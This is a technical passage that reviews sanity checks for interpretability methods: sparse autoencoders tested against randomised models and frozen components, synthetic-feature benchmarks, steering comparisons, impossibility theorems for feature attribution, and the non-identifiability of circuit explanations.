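To test a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can randomise either the SAE or the language model whose activations it rewrites. Training an SAE as usual on a randomised language model tests whether the SAE's scores depend on anything the language model learned. To test whether the scores depend on what the SAE learned, researchers keep the language model and randomise part of the SAE. They have tried both, and in each case some of the scores stayed surprisingly high.

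### How researchers score an SAE

An SAE's encoder computes each latent's strength $z_i$ from an activation vector $a$, and its decoder uses these strengths to combine the latents' directions $d_i$ into a reconstruction $\hat{a}$. Researchers commonly use four kinds of score to evaluate SAEs.

Explained variance measures how close the reconstruction is to the original:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar{a}\rVert^2}$$

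where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returns the average scores 0.

A language model writes a description of a latent from passages in which the latent is strongly active. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages. The description score is high if these predictions are right.

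Sparse probing tests whether single latents correspond to familiar concepts, such as the language of a text. The tester uses labelled examples to find the latent that best separates examples with the concept from those without it, then trains a probe on that latent alone. Some versions use the best five latents.

Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes the model's output in the intended way. In the RAVEL benchmark, the tester takes the activations for "Paris", replaces some latents' strengths with those for "Tokyo", and lets the model continue. After a successful edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves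 the others.

Description scores and sparse probing depend only on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines. Explained variance and causal editing also depend on the decoder's directions.

### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

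- the normal trained model
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, except that the model keeps its learned word vectors
- the model as it was before training began
- a control that keeps the trained weights but receives a new random vector for every word, so that "horse" has a different vector each time it occurs

Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the activations, with 32 latents active at a time. For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, describe each one. Llama was then given passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on the marked words.

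In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control did little better than guessing. The randomised versions' explained variance and other standard measures were also broadly closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The randomised versions did relatively badly at the smallest size, but their gap with the trained models narrowed as the models grew. This may explain why Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a one-layer model, found that description scores did separate a trained model from a random one.

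Models with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model with its initial random weights did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because redrawing preserved the typical size of the weights in each layer, which can change a great deal during training.

Description scores also depended little on the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1b, Heap and colleagues trained much smaller SAEs, with twice as many latents as activation dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed activations clearly less well, but their description scores were similar.

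### Why a random network has latents that make sense

A language model's input already has the kind of structure that SAEs look for. Suppose that each input vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, $a = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer that multiplies the input by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wa = (WD)z$$

The random layer changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves $z$ the same. If an entry of $z$ stood for the word "horse" before the layer, it still does afterwards, and an SAE may be able to find it.

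Real networks also have nonlinear layers, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with a ReLU. They made artificial inputs from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared them with random noise. SAEs could reconstruct the structured inputs with far fewer active latents than they needed for the noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through the random network, because the noise had become easier to reconstruct sparsely. A random network may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results with language models.

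The latents of the trained and untrained models differed in a way that the description scores did not capture. In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9b, one latent was active on the word "trainers", whether it referred to tennis coaches, medical training equipment or running shoes. A language model can easily learn to predict when such a latent is active, but the latent only identifies a word. In the trained model, a latent in the eighth layer was active in phrases about economic development.

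To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy $H$ of each latent's activity over different tokens, which are words or parts of words. The formula is the same as in the revised randomisation test for saliency maps, but instead of each bin's share of the pixels, it uses each token's share of the latent's total activity in the passages that activate it most. A latent that is active only on the token "trainers" has $H = 0$, and one that is equally active on four tokens has $H = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. In the trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. The average was usually lower in the randomised models and did not show this rise.

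A high $H$ is not enough to show that a latent is abstract, because the control had high values throughout and its latents made no sense. Only the trained model had some latents that were active on many different words and still had accurate descriptions. The measure can also miss abstraction. A latent that is active on "bank" only when it means the side of a river has $H = 0$, although the model must use the context to tell which meaning is intended. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary.

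They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. A random network that gives each word a consistent vector does represent words, so a latent for "trainers" may correctly explain it. Yona and Greenfeld make a similar defence of saliency maps that highlight the same digit for trained and random networks. But anyone who cites a high average description score as evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned has to explain why a random model gets a similar score.

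### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In the frozen decoder version, the directions $d_i$ are fixed at random values and the encoder learns as usual. In the frozen encoder version, the encoder's vectors are fixed at random values, and the SAE learns only the decoder and the thresholds above which latents become active. In the soft-frozen decoder version, the encoder learns freely, and the directions start at random values and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

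The main experiments used the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. The SAEs had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time. BatchTopK SAEs keep the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
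|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| BatchTopK, frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| BatchTopK, frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| JumpReLU, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| JumpReLU, soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
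| JumpReLU, frozen decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU, frozen encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

According to the paper's abstract, the random baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every score. The fully frozen versions are far behind on explained variance and also behind on editing.

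If doing nothing scores about 0.5, the editing gap is larger than it looks. One of the frozen SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B supports this baseline. It explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was exactly at chance, yet its editing score was 0.485. Measured from 0.5, the fully trained SAEs in the table gain about 0.22, the frozen encoders 0.12 to 0.14, and the frozen decoders only about 0.05. The near-ties at a later layer of Gemma and on Llama would then be weak evidence that random SAEs edit as well as trained ones, because even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, barely better than doing nothing.

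The closest result for a fully frozen version is in probing with one latent, where the frozen decoders trail by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is within the noise of the test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated that two single scores on this test must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Averaging over three runs reduces the noise, but differences between training runs add more. On a newer version of the test, which uses 113 labelled datasets instead of 5, a difference of 0.004 is enough. With five latents, the fully trained SAEs in the table lead every baseline by at least 0.05.

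Korznikov and colleagues also tested the gaps for statistical significance across both models and all the frozen versions. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, a real but modest gap can easily miss significance, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that frozen and fully trained SAEs perform equally well.

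### Whether a partly trained SAE is a random baseline

The soft-frozen decoder has the best claim to match a fully trained SAE, but it is not very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. At that limit, a latent's direction is

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is its random starting direction and $u$ is a learned direction at right angles to it. The lengths fit because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. If the model represents a concept by a direction at right angles to $r$, training can set $u$ equal to that direction, and the latent will have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$ with any given concept, and even the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

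Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary concept lying within the permitted range of any latent is less than $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments". The calculation does show that its latents almost certainly cannot reach a similarity of 0.8 or more with such a concept. But they could still be related to the concept, since a latent could reach a similarity of 0.6, which is about 30 times what chance would typically give.

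Their own results suggest that the learned part accounts for much of the performance. They repeated the experiment with tighter limits on a BatchTopK SAE. The table adds a frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, as well as the length of the learned part, calculated from the limit.

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
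| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.720 |

Allowing a learned part of length 0.31 recovers more than half of the explained variance that the frozen decoder lost, and about three quarters of the loss in editing. A small amount of learning is very effective here, but this doesn't mean that learning is unnecessary.

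The two decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, with about 170 million weights. Description scores and probing depend only on the encoder, so for those scores these SAEs are mostly trained. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE had an average description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version, so constraining the decoder hardly affects how predictable the latents are. Guessing would give 0.50. Testing random patterns of activity requires freezing the encoder. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

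The soft-frozen results do support the paper's narrower claim that these scores cannot verify an SAE's directions. If the editing score stays the same when a latent must keep a large random component, a good score cannot show that the latent's direction is the one the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the scores, not SAEs in general. They also recommend reading the gap on each score separately instead of declaring an overall pass or failure, which is a good way to read their own table too.

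### Why random directions still carry information

Even a random direction gives some information about the input, because the strength of an activation along it depends on everything in the activation. Suppose French and English passages form two round clouds of activations in 2,304 dimensions, with centres 10 standard deviations apart. A classifier that uses the line between the centres is almost always right. Along a typical random direction, the centres are only about 0.2 standard deviations apart, and a classifier is right about 54% of the time.

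Sparse probing, however, uses labelled examples to choose the best of 73,728 latents rather than a typical one. The best random direction has a similarity of about 0.09 with the line between the centres, so the clouds are about 0.9 standard deviations apart along that direction, and accuracy rises to about 67%. The whole improvement comes from using labels to search a large dictionary, since no latent has learned anything about French.

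The 67% still shows that the activations distinguish French from English. A frozen SAE receives the activations of a trained language model, so its probing score can reflect whatever that model learned. That score is a reasonable estimate of what a tester can get by searching a large set of random mixtures, and the trained SAE's lead over it measures what the SAE's own training adds.

### Testing SAEs on data with known features

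Researchers can avoid these ambiguities by making artificial activations from directions they chose, then checking whether an SAE finds those directions. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions, or features, in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features of varying strength, and each SAE had 3,200 latents, with 20 active on average. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

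When every feature was equally common, the result depended on the SAE's design. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200 features, although it explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU did similarly badly, as did Matryoshka, in which smaller sets of latents must also reconstruct the activations by themselves.

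Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as happens in real data. The most common could appear in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were common ones, so the percentages somewhat overstate the failure. With this range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. Still, a researcher looking for a rare feature, such as one connected with a dangerous behaviour, could not tell from the explained variance whether the SAE had found it. Rarity also does not explain why BatchTopK failed when all the features were equally common.

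Korznikov and colleagues use artificial data with unusually many active features for the number of dimensions. Real activations could be easier in this respect, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because real features are also correlated. If $m$ random features are active in $n$ dimensions, they disturb the reading of any other feature by about $\sqrt{m/n}$ of a typical feature's strength. This is $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ in the artificial data and would be $\sqrt{160/2304} \approx 0.26$ in Gemma if 160 features were active, but nobody knows how many features are active in real activations.

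*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Many of the features form hierarchies, so that one for "golden retriever" could be active only when one for "dog" is. The features are also correlated and differ in how often they are active. The SAEs have fewer latents (4,096) than there are features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the same of SAEs for language models.

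They match each latent to a feature and measure how well its activity indicates that the feature is present, using the F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained directly on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the information was available and the SAEs missed some of it. The 0.88 is not directly comparable to the 7% to 9% in Korznikov and colleagues' test, because the F1 score is averaged over latents and a feature that no latent represents does not lower it.

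Explained variance was again a poor measure of how well an SAE had found the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, had the best reconstructions but were poor at finding the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well.

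It is less clear which SAE design works best. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench and found that TopK matched the features best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but they did not include TopK in their comparison. The two groups also used different training settings and different measures of recovery. TopK's success on SynthSAEBench did not extend to language models, where frozen TopK SAEs remained competitive with trained ones.

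Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when the features are fixed directions is very unlikely to work on a real model. A good result is weaker evidence about real models, since their features may not be fixed directions, and nobody knows how many there are or how they are correlated.

Researchers can also use data with known features to test the scores. Chanin examined a score called Spurious Correlation Removal, which measures whether deleting latents can remove a deliberate bias from a classifier, such as treating every doctor as a man. When the test deleted many latents, SAEs closer to the true features tended to score worse. On Gemma, this score and a related one fell during training when 500 latents were deleted, as if training made the SAE worse. Other scores did better, but only 7 of 34 could reliably distinguish four similar SAEs,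 and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

### Steering

Researchers also use SAEs to steer a model, which means changing its activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. The usual method sets one latent's strength $z_f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decodes the result and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen latent cancels, leaving

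$$a_{\text{new}} = a + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the latent's direction $d_f$, and a poor reconstruction elsewhere does no harm.

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, compared SAEs with other ways of steering a language model. GPT-4o rated each steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the score 0. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and asking the model to mention the concept worked much better than any method that changed its activations.

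Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the SAEs did badly partly because their latents had poor labels. *AxBench* relied on descriptions written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. If a latent was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", they gave it that label. They discarded latents with little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

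With these changes, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Their result shows that an SAE can contain directions that steer well, and that *AxBench* understated how well the best ones work. It is weaker evidence about a typical latent, since they used labelled data to select a few dozen latents from a very large dictionary.

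The same selection could be run on an SAE with a frozen decoder. In sparse probing, choosing from a large dictionary makes random latents look useful, because even a weak relation to a concept improves a classifier. Random latents should be less likely to pass a steering test, because with a similarity of 0.09, less than 1% of the squared length of the change would lie along the concept's direction, and the rest would push the model in other directions. If the trained SAE's best latents steered well and the frozen SAE's did not, that would be better evidence of learned directions than a lead of 0.03 in probing.

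## Proofs: when an explanation cannot beat a guess

Experiments with random rankings and randomised networks cover only the networks tested, whereas a proof can cover every network of a certain kind. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit on SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other explainer with two common properties. A person who sees only the attribution has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss at predicting how the output responds to a change in one input.

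### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a model has one input, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The output of $f(x) = x$ rises with the input, and the output of $g(x) = 1 - x$ falls. Both models output 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, and both have an average output of 0.5. An explainer that reports the difference between the output and the average gives 0 for both models at this point, so a reader cannot tell from that number whether raising the input would raise or lower the output.

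The property behind this example is completeness. The attributions of a complete explainer $\Phi$ always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

SHAP usually uses the training data as its baseline, while Integrated Gradients uses a single reference point. With only one input, there is nothing to divide among inputs, so completeness alone determines the attribution.

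The other property, linearity, concerns models that add up a separate function of each input, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. The attribution to input $j$ must then be the same as if $f_j$ were the whole model. For such a model, the two properties together force

$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E} f_j(X_j)$$

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The plain gradient is not complete.

A complete attribution can explain well why an output differs from the baseline, but it can mislead people who use it to predict what would happen if an input changed. In Sundararajan and colleagues' network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, Integrated Gradients correctly credits the input at $x = 2$ with the whole output. A small change in $x$ has no effect there, as the gradient of zero correctly indicates.

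### The theorem

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as input $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. They answer by applying a rule, which may be random, to the attribution. The specificity is the lowest probability that they answer "rising" across all models whose output rises near $x$, and the sensitivity is the lowest probability that they answer "falling" across all models whose output falls there.

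Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "falling" with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1 - \tau$, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any complete and linear explainer and any rule for reading its attributions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "responds to the input" and "does not respond".

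The theorem has two conditions. First, the baseline must include some values of the input outside the range in question, and a single training example there is enough. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition when both behaviours are piecewise linear.

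The proof relies on changing the model far from $x$, which changes its average output, and therefore the attribution, without changing anything near $x$. Suppose the input is again uniform and the range of interest is 0.4 to 0.6. If the model outputs $x$ up to 0.6 and continues from there with slope $s$, its average output is $0.42 + 0.08s$, so its attribution at 0.5 is $0.08(1 - s)$.

| Slope above 0.6 | Average output | Attribution at 0.5 |
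|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.90 | −0.40 |

The three models are identical up to 0.6. The model in the last row rises everywhere, yet its attribution is negative. We can give a rising model any attribution by choosing $s$, and the same method works for a falling model, so every attribution belongs to some rising model and some falling one. If a rule outputs "falling" with probability $p$ for a given attribution, its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$.

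Unsurprisingly, any explanation shorter than the model will fit several different models. The theorem is strong because these models differ in exactly the respect the person is asking about.

People do ask such questions. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether to raise or lower some figure, and a hospital may want to know whether a classifier responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which concluded from near-zero Shapley values (which SHAP computes) that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The near-zero values do not establish that conclusion, though it may be true.

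### How far the theorem reaches

A rule that fails for one contrived model might still work for most of the networks that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. One example is the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take $n = 2$ and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.75. The attribution is $(a - 1) - 0.75a = 0.25a - 1$, and the slope is $2a - 1$. The slope is positive when $a$ is above 0.5, but the attribution only when $a$ is above 4, so their signs disagree for about 31% of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25% to 50% for this family. But the rate depends heavily on the baseline. With 0.8 as the single reference point, the signs would disagree for only about 2% of the models.

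They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's outputs to get the correct answers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting which direction would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. On the tables, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, every explainer did about as well as guessing. The image features were single pixels, which usually have little effect, so this result is weaker evidence about the larger regions that people notice in a heatmap.

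The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Méloux and colleagues' dead salmon paper describes it too broadly, as a result about all attribution methods. The gradient, for example, detects perfectly whether the output responds to small enough changes to an input, while a complete and linear method has no better guarantee than a guess on the same question. However, the gradient does not show what a larger change would do. The theorem also does not explain why Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking in ROAR, because ROAR tested something different.

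For a well-defined question, there is a more direct method, which is to change the input and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this for the question of whether a model responds to a feature at all. The tester tries $n$ random values of the feature within a range $\delta$ and reports a response if the output changes enough at any of them. This never accuses a model of using a feature that it ignores. If a change of 1 in the feature can change the output by at most $L$, the chance of detecting a response of size $\varepsilon$ is at least

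$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fraction is 0.4, and five queries give a chance of $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. That is feasible for a small network but not for every pixel in every image, and the result answers only one question about one input. Still, an explainer is of little use if it does worse than a few queries on the question its user cares about.

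### One network with many explanations

Bilodeau and colleagues' proof involves different models that share one explanation. Conversely, a single model can have several explanations that contradict one another but fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could determine it uniquely. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the researchers' tests.

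*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines this for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the algorithm a network carries out and where in the network each step happens. The researchers chose networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

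They first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to match its activations. The average circuit had about 536 valid sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. To test a match, a researcher records the neurons' activations on one input and pastes them into the network while it processes another. The network's output should then change as the formula's output would if the corresponding intermediate value were copied the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which this happens. With only two candidate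 formulas, they found 159 matches with perfect accuracy.

The paper lists many of the explanations for another network, which shows how two explanations can conflict. In one circuit, one neuron in the second hidden layer can be labelled "the answer is no" and its neighbour "the answer is yes". The output neuron may then be reversing the first or copying the second. Both descriptions fit every activation, but they lead to different predictions for what would happen if an engineer changed only one of the two neurons.

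The totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. Two of the four formulas that fitted that second network use the same neurons for the same distinctions, with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. But many of the conflicts are real, and choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. In Méloux and colleagues' experiment on size, fewer than 2% of the networks they trained had exactly one match for the formulas, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

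It is unclear how many explanations to expect in a language model, which is far larger than these networks and trained on far more tasks, because those two differences seem to have opposite effects. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not confined to logic gates.

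### When any algorithm fits

The swapping test belongs to a theory called causal abstraction. A network counts as implementing an algorithm if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and swaps in the network have the same effects as the corresponding swaps in the algorithm. The map need not match each variable with a single neuron. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space, but the theory also permits nonlinear ones.

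Without that restriction, the test becomes empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the maps can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task passes as an explanation of every network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
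- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The last assumption excludes algorithms whose outputs differ from the network's, which limits the paper's claim that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. The third assumption can fail in some language models, though Sutter and colleagues argue that it rarely does.

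The proof works because, if the activations still identify the input, the map can decode the input and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After a swap, the map can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required output. A perfect score is then due to the power of the map, much as a powerful probe can score well by memorising labels.

Sutter and colleagues went beyond the theorem by testing networks that could not do the task. They gave Pythia language models a text in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the models had to name the receiver. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task. But with an eight-layer network as the map, the algorithm matched models of every size almost perfectly, even when their weights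 were random. The order of the names was available from the text, like the sentiment that a probe detected in a random BERT.

Linear maps gave more sensible results, coming close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. Testing on new names also helped, because the complex map had low accuracy on texts whose names did not appear in its training texts. A researcher who reports a match should therefore at least test it on new names.

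The theorem does not apply if only linear maps are allowed, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a map when networks do not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this assumption some support. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained for particular tasks do. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes how even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The most restricted maps, pure rotations, avoided this kind of error but failed to find meaningful variables in harder tasks.

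*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, that agreement may not determine where the network represents each variable. To determine the locations, a researcher also has to require that separate variables be represented in separate parts of the network.

### Fixing the task in advance

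Méloux and colleagues propose in the dead salmon paper that researchers specify three things before they look for an explanation. These are the questions that the explanation must answer and how much each one matters ($\mu$), the explanations allowed ($\mathcal{E}$), and the measure of error ($D$). Together they make up an interpretability task. The total error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathcal{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

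where $q(\mathcal{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation. The task is identifiable if one allowed explanation has a lower error than all the others, ignoring differences that the researchers have agreed not to count.

The earlier model answers yes if (A and B) or (C and D). Suppose the questions are the model's answers on all 16 inputs, equally weighted, and rules can use at most two facts. "Yes if A and B" and "yes if C and D" are then each wrong on three inputs, so the task is not identifiable. If C and D are each true only one time in ten, the second rule is wrong about 25% of the time, far more often than the first, so "yes if A and B" becomes the only best explanation. Allowing rules with four facts would also break the tie, because the model's full rule makes no errors.

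Méloux and colleagues argue that people may choose different tasks for different purposes, but that the best explanation for a chosen task is an objective matter. Choosing well is difficult because a narrow set of questions may leave many explanations tied, while a broad one takes more data to test. Allowing a wider range of explanations makes a close fit easier to find, but also makes ties more likely. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report every explanation the evidence doesn't rule out, instead of picking one.

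A unique winner can still be a poor explanation. In the second version of the task, "yes if A and B" wins even though it omits half of the model's rule. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely, which often lets a tester check the answer by querying the model, whichever explanation wins.

There is also a case for accepting explanations that aren't unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, discusses the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a model. The paper describes a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that a common kind of intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still allowed prediction and control. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian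 formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions.

The comparison with physics holds only if the competing explanations make the same predictions wherever someone will use them. Suppose every horse photograph in a test set carries a source tag. "It detects the horse" and "it detects the tag" then predict the classifier's answers equally well, and someone who will only use such photographs can accept either explanation. But an auditor who wants to know what the classifier will do with untagged photographs needs to test it on them, and at least one of the two explanations will then fail.

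## Edge cases and purpose-built networks: tests whose answer follows from the construction

Several explanations can fit a trained network equally well, so researchers may never be able to tell from its behaviour which one is right. They can avoid this problem by choosing a computation and then building a network that performs it, so that they know the correct explanation before they run the explainer.

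### The design of a known-answer test

Suppose the model is $f(a, b) = 2a + b$ and the input is $(1, 3)$, so the output is 5. This model has more than one correct attribution, even though its workings are fully known. The gradient is $(2, 1)$, because raising $a$ by 1 adds 2 to the output and raising $b$ by 1 adds 1. Gradient times input is $(2, 3)$, which divides the output of 5 between the two inputs. SHAP compares each input with its average, so if both averages are 1, it gives $(0, 2)$. The gradient ranks $a$ first, and the other two methods rank $b$ first.

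A tester therefore has to decide both what the model computes and what the explainer should return. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) object in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* that earlier tests used the coefficients of a linear model, here 2 and 1, as the correct answer for LIME and SHAP. SHAP measures each feature's contribution relative to an average, and LIME rescales the inputs before it fits its own linear model. Either method could fail such a test while correctly reporting a different quantity.

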